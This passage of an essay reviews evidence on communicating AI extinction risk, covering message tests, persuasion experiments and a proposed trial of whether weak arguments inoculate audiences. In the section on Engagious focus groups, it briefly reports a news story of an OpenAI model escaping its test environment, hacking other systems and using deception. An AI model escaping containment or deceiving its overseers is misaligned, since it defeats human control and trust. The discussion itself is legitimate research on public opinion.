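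Alfour and the people who think everyone has already heard the argument may both be partly right, since a person can know the plot of *The Terminator* without knowing that AI researchers take extinction seriously. Waiting looks unattractive either way, because people who have heard a bad version already have a first impression, and those who have heard nothing may not hear a better version in time. But if Alfour is right, more people have yet to form a first impression, so it matters more that the first version they hear is good. ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in person, which conveys the argument about as accurately as lobbying can, so its success with them supports speaking plainly more than mass outreach.

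Readers dispute the size of that success. A critic replying to Alfour's post counted only about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The critic looked up what five of them had said about AI and found that only one had spoken about superintelligence. Another reader argued that politicians would need much deeper persuasion to pass a law that stops companies making money than to sign a vague statement. Alfour answered that the result at least showed the experts were wrong about what politicians were willing to hear.

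### When a weak campaign pays

In the invented example, a weak campaign produces a net gain only when less than about 12 percent of its audience will later hear the strong version. More generally, if *q* is the share who will later hear the strong version, and the campaign gains *g* per hundred people who never hear it and loses *L* per hundred who do, the campaign produces a net gain when *q* is below *g*/(*g* + *L*).

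A strong case can help only if people hear it before the important decisions are made. Suppose each year it reaches 5 percent of the people who haven't yet heard it. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to reach the break-even share. If the decisions come sooner than that, the weak campaign is the better choice.

| Gain from the weak version | Loss among those who later hear the strong one | Break-even *q* | Years to reach it |
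|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 12% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 15 | 40% | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 10 |
| 10 | 3 | 77% | 29 |

If 80 of every 100 people had already met a weak version of the argument elsewhere, and another one did them no further harm, the loss would be 3 instead of 15. Widespread exposure through other media can therefore change the answer as much as a fivefold increase in the campaign's gain.

With the original figures, a weak campaign makes sense only if the deadline is very close. Some people think it is. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Short timelines also leave less time to repair any damage, but that matters only for people whom a better argument would have reached.

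For some audiences, *q* is high whatever the timeline. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) argues that advocates should talk directly to the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will decide how much political will there is. If 90 percent of them will later get a good briefing, a clumsy first approach gains 0.2 supporters and loses 13.5 for every hundred people approached. So the argument for caution can be right about officials and researchers who will go on to study the subject properly, even if it is wrong about the general public, most of whom will never get a briefing.

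The calculation treats everyone who accepts the conclusion as equally valuable. Karnofsky's story gives us reason to doubt this, since someone who comes away from a weak message wanting to win a race to build AI has not helped. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* raises a more extreme case. It suggests that violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear and anger into political action. These harms come from people who were persuaded, so they are a reason to be careful even if idea inoculation never happens.

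*Cause Exploration Prizes* proposes a compromise between silence and a mass campaign, in which outreach starts with focus groups and pilots and expands gradually. A pilot that surveys people straight after a message could estimate fairly cheaply how much the message persuades them, but estimating how much harder it makes them to persuade later would take a two-stage trial like the one rsturrock proposed.

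## What experiments on AI risk messages show

Most researchers who study AI risk messages show people a message once and immediately ask what they think. This can reveal whether the message backfires, but not whether it makes people resist a later one.

### An audience that had heard it before

Nearly everyone surveyed at a Harvard event in March 2026 had heard about AI risk before. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments gathered from colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered anonymous surveys both before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI is to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if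 companies carry on largely unimpeded.

The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Had heard about the argument | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
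| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard more about AI risk had already taken the familiar arguments into account, so the talk gave them less that was new. Their smaller change could still look like inoculation, because the groups started with similar estimates and those who changed less also tended to end up lower. Kestin and Soares asked only how much people had heard, not how good it was. But someone who has heard a little is more likely than an expert to know only a garbled version, as the accountant does, and the people who had heard a little changed their estimates the most.

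Anyone put off the subject by a bad first version of the argument probably did not attend the talk. Before it began, 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure.

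### Tests of which message people prefer

Campaigners tend to test which message to use, not whether a weak one makes people harder to persuade later. The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, ran one such test in October 2025 with the agency Blue State and a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction came last.

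Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages about AI risk but didn't measure whether any of them changed people's beliefs. Someone can find a warning about extinction convincing and still pick the one about jobs. The test therefore doesn't show how persuasive a message is on a first or second hearing. The researchers think extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience of anything similar. A cautious advocate might instead blame years of poor explanations, and we can't tell from the rankings who is right.

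According to the LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, ran a British randomised trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 adults read about harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. In a funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab said it wanted to find out why so few of the people who worry about AI join a campaign. The low score for extinction is discouraging for campaign organisers, but it doesn't mean that readers became harder to persuade.

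The same post cites Seismic polling in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, while warnings became more common. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, describe this concern as steady at around 60 percent across various polls. If concern did fall, the warnings may have made people resistant, or people may have got used to AI.

Some focus groups in the summer of 2026 came closer to comparing a weak version of the argument with a strong one. Engagious, a message-testing firm, had American liberals and conservatives turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to warnings about AI. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found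 it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

News then broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception, in an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives with this story in the second script, and respondents no longer dismissed catastrophic risk as fearmongering. If the same conservatives attended both rounds, the strong version worked even though they had heard a weak one first. Engagious doesn't report whether they did, and gives no sample size. It also had no comparison group that heard only the second script, so even if the participants were the same, the results couldn't show whether the first script did any harm.

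The second script included an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. People responded by bringing up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thought the admission gave people a familiar reference point. This suggests knowing the films doesn't always stop people from taking the argument seriously.

### Earlier studies of changing beliefs

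Alexander ran a larger experiment in 2016 and described it in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. He asked about three thousand readers to read one of five essays, depending on the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI is dangerous, and the fifth was about whether we live in a simulation. Concern about AI risk rose by about 0.5 points on a ten-point scale. The four AI essays were significantly more persuasive than the simulation essay, but did not differ significantly from each other. A month later, about two-thirds of the gain remained.

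Only about 2 percent of the readers had never heard of the debate, so this study too mostly tested later messages. Familiarity made no clear difference, unlike at Harvard. Readers who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander didn't consider very different from the overall figure. He didn't ask how good their earlier sources had been either.

The comments show how hard it is to tell in advance which version of the argument is weak, because a passage that answers one person's main doubt can make another stop reading. One reader gave up on an essay when the writer told readers they were probably thinking that a clever machine would see that maximising paperclips is stupid. The reader hadn't thought this and felt patronised. The writer had included the objection because he expected most people to raise it, and he conceded that guessing at readers' thoughts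 may have put some of them off.

Other researchers studied members of the public, many of whom had probably thought much less about AI than Alexander's readers. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of extinction risks. The group showed each of 500 American and Dutch people one of ten articles or videos. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. One of the videos, "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E" by the YouTuber PewDiePie, was probably not the kind of high-fidelity outreach Vaughan recommended.

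In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and the average estimate rose after every one. It rose most, by 11 points, after a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky argued for shutting down AI development. This gives some support to Soares's view that blunt warnings work. On a scale from 0 to 10, concern rose by 0.7 and 0.9 points after two items from Fox News and by 1.3 to 1.5 points after the others. Fewer participants trusted Fox News, which seems to have made its items less persuasive, but they didn't make people less concerned. Neither study had a control group, so some of the increase may have come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

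Wilson got an even more encouraging result in a pilot with 100 people, where 79 percent said that a three-minute text had made them more concerned. But 20 of the participants were friends and family, and Wilson asked people to judge how their own views had changed, which makes it easy to give a polite answer.

The best evidence on first messages comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text, while a control group saw none. In two of the experiments, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 and 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Five headlines leave out nearly every step of the AI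 risk argument, so this is a reasonable test of whether an incomplete version backfires, and on average it did not.

### When the answer comes with the argument

In the small first round of a 2024 survey, more people moved away from the argument they had read than toward it. Katja Grace and Nathan Young surveyed about 570 Americans in all for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and Grace described the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the first round, Grace and Young printed counterarguments under each argument. Afterwards, 21 people in that round lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this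 uneven would happen about once in 80 polls.

Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments. In the main round of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

The first round resembles McGuire's procedure because people read an argument together with someone else's answer to it. But McGuire then gave his students a strong attack on their belief and measured how strongly they still held the belief, whereas Grace and Young stopped after the first message. The 21 people may have found the counterarguments convincing, which would be ordinary persuasion rather than inoculation.

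At Harvard, Kestin also raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them, and estimates went up. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that future surveys similarly print a response after each counterargument. The two audiences were too different for a fair comparison, but a televised debate may do more harm if nobody answers the sceptic than if a competent advocate does.

The poll also shows why we shouldn't read much into individual drops in people's risk estimates. Grace and Young included a dummy argument, presented as a reason AI might threaten humanity, that said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. Many of the 15 percent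 who lowered their estimates in the main round may have been guessing both times.

### Why rare backfire doesn't settle the question

Backfire is uncommon on other subjects too. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock describe three experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People who read evidence against their view did not become more attached to it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested factual corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,000 people. They expected some corrections to make people believe the false claim more strongly, but found no reliable sign of this.

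Neither pair set out to test weak arguments, which Fernbach and colleagues found can lower belief. The AI risk studies didn't test many either, since they mostly used professional journalism, published essays and prepared scripts. Nobody has measured the effect of hearing the argument secondhand from someone who only partly remembers it.

Weak arguments could inoculate people without backfiring. The weak version in the invented example produced a small gain at first, like the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

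The lack of backfire counts against one explanation of how inoculation might work. If the accountant took her colleague's poor argument as a sign that no better one existed, her belief should have fallen at lunch. Such drops seem unusual, at least with the kinds of message researchers have tried. But she could also leave lunch slightly more worried and still later mistake her friend's explanation for the one she had already heard, which a survey taken straight after lunch wouldn't detect.

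### The missing trial

In 2021, rsturrock proposed a trial that would detect idea inoculation. It would compare students who hear a poor talk and then a good one two weeks later with students whose first talk is on an unrelated subject. Nobody seems to have published results from this trial or a similar one on AI risk.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in February, May and June 2024 and excluded anyone who had taken part before, a sensible precaution in a study of first messages. They could have come close to testing idea inoculation by inviting back both the February headline readers and the February control group and giving everyone the full AI risk argument. Comparing the two groups could have shown whether the headlines made the argument less persuasive.

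The trial wouldn't have to be huge. Suppose that, as in the invented example, the strong version alone persuades 40 percent of people, but only 25 percent are persuaded after hearing both versions. Researchers would need about 150 people in each of the two groups to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that effect at the 5 percent significance level. If hearing the weak version lowered the figure only from 40 to 35 percent, they would need about 1,470 people in each group. That total of about 2,940 is still fewer than Social Change Lab recruited.

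Keeping participants for two weeks may be harder than recruiting them. One commenter counted 3,627 people in Alexander's first survey and 2,347 in the follow-up a month later. At that rate, researchers would need to start with about 4,500 people to finish with 2,940. Dropouts could also bias the result. If the poor talk bored or annoyed some people so much that they didn't return, those who remained would be unusually sympathetic, and the trial might miss a real inoculation effect. Researchers should pay people enough to return, and check whether more drop out after the poor talk than after the unrelated one.

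They would also have to choose a talk that is actually weak. The proposal relies on people's ratings of each speaker, but people in the AI Impacts poll rated an argument about music well. A safer method would be to write a talk that omits specific steps or gets them wrong, and to check beforehand that it gives listeners the misunderstanding that advocates fear.

The remaining difficulty is finding people with no first impression. Before showing people anything, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to name three likely causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from about 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023. Many more have probably seen *The Terminator*. If most students already know a bad version of the argument, the trial will measure the harm done by another one, which could be much smaller than the harm done by the first.
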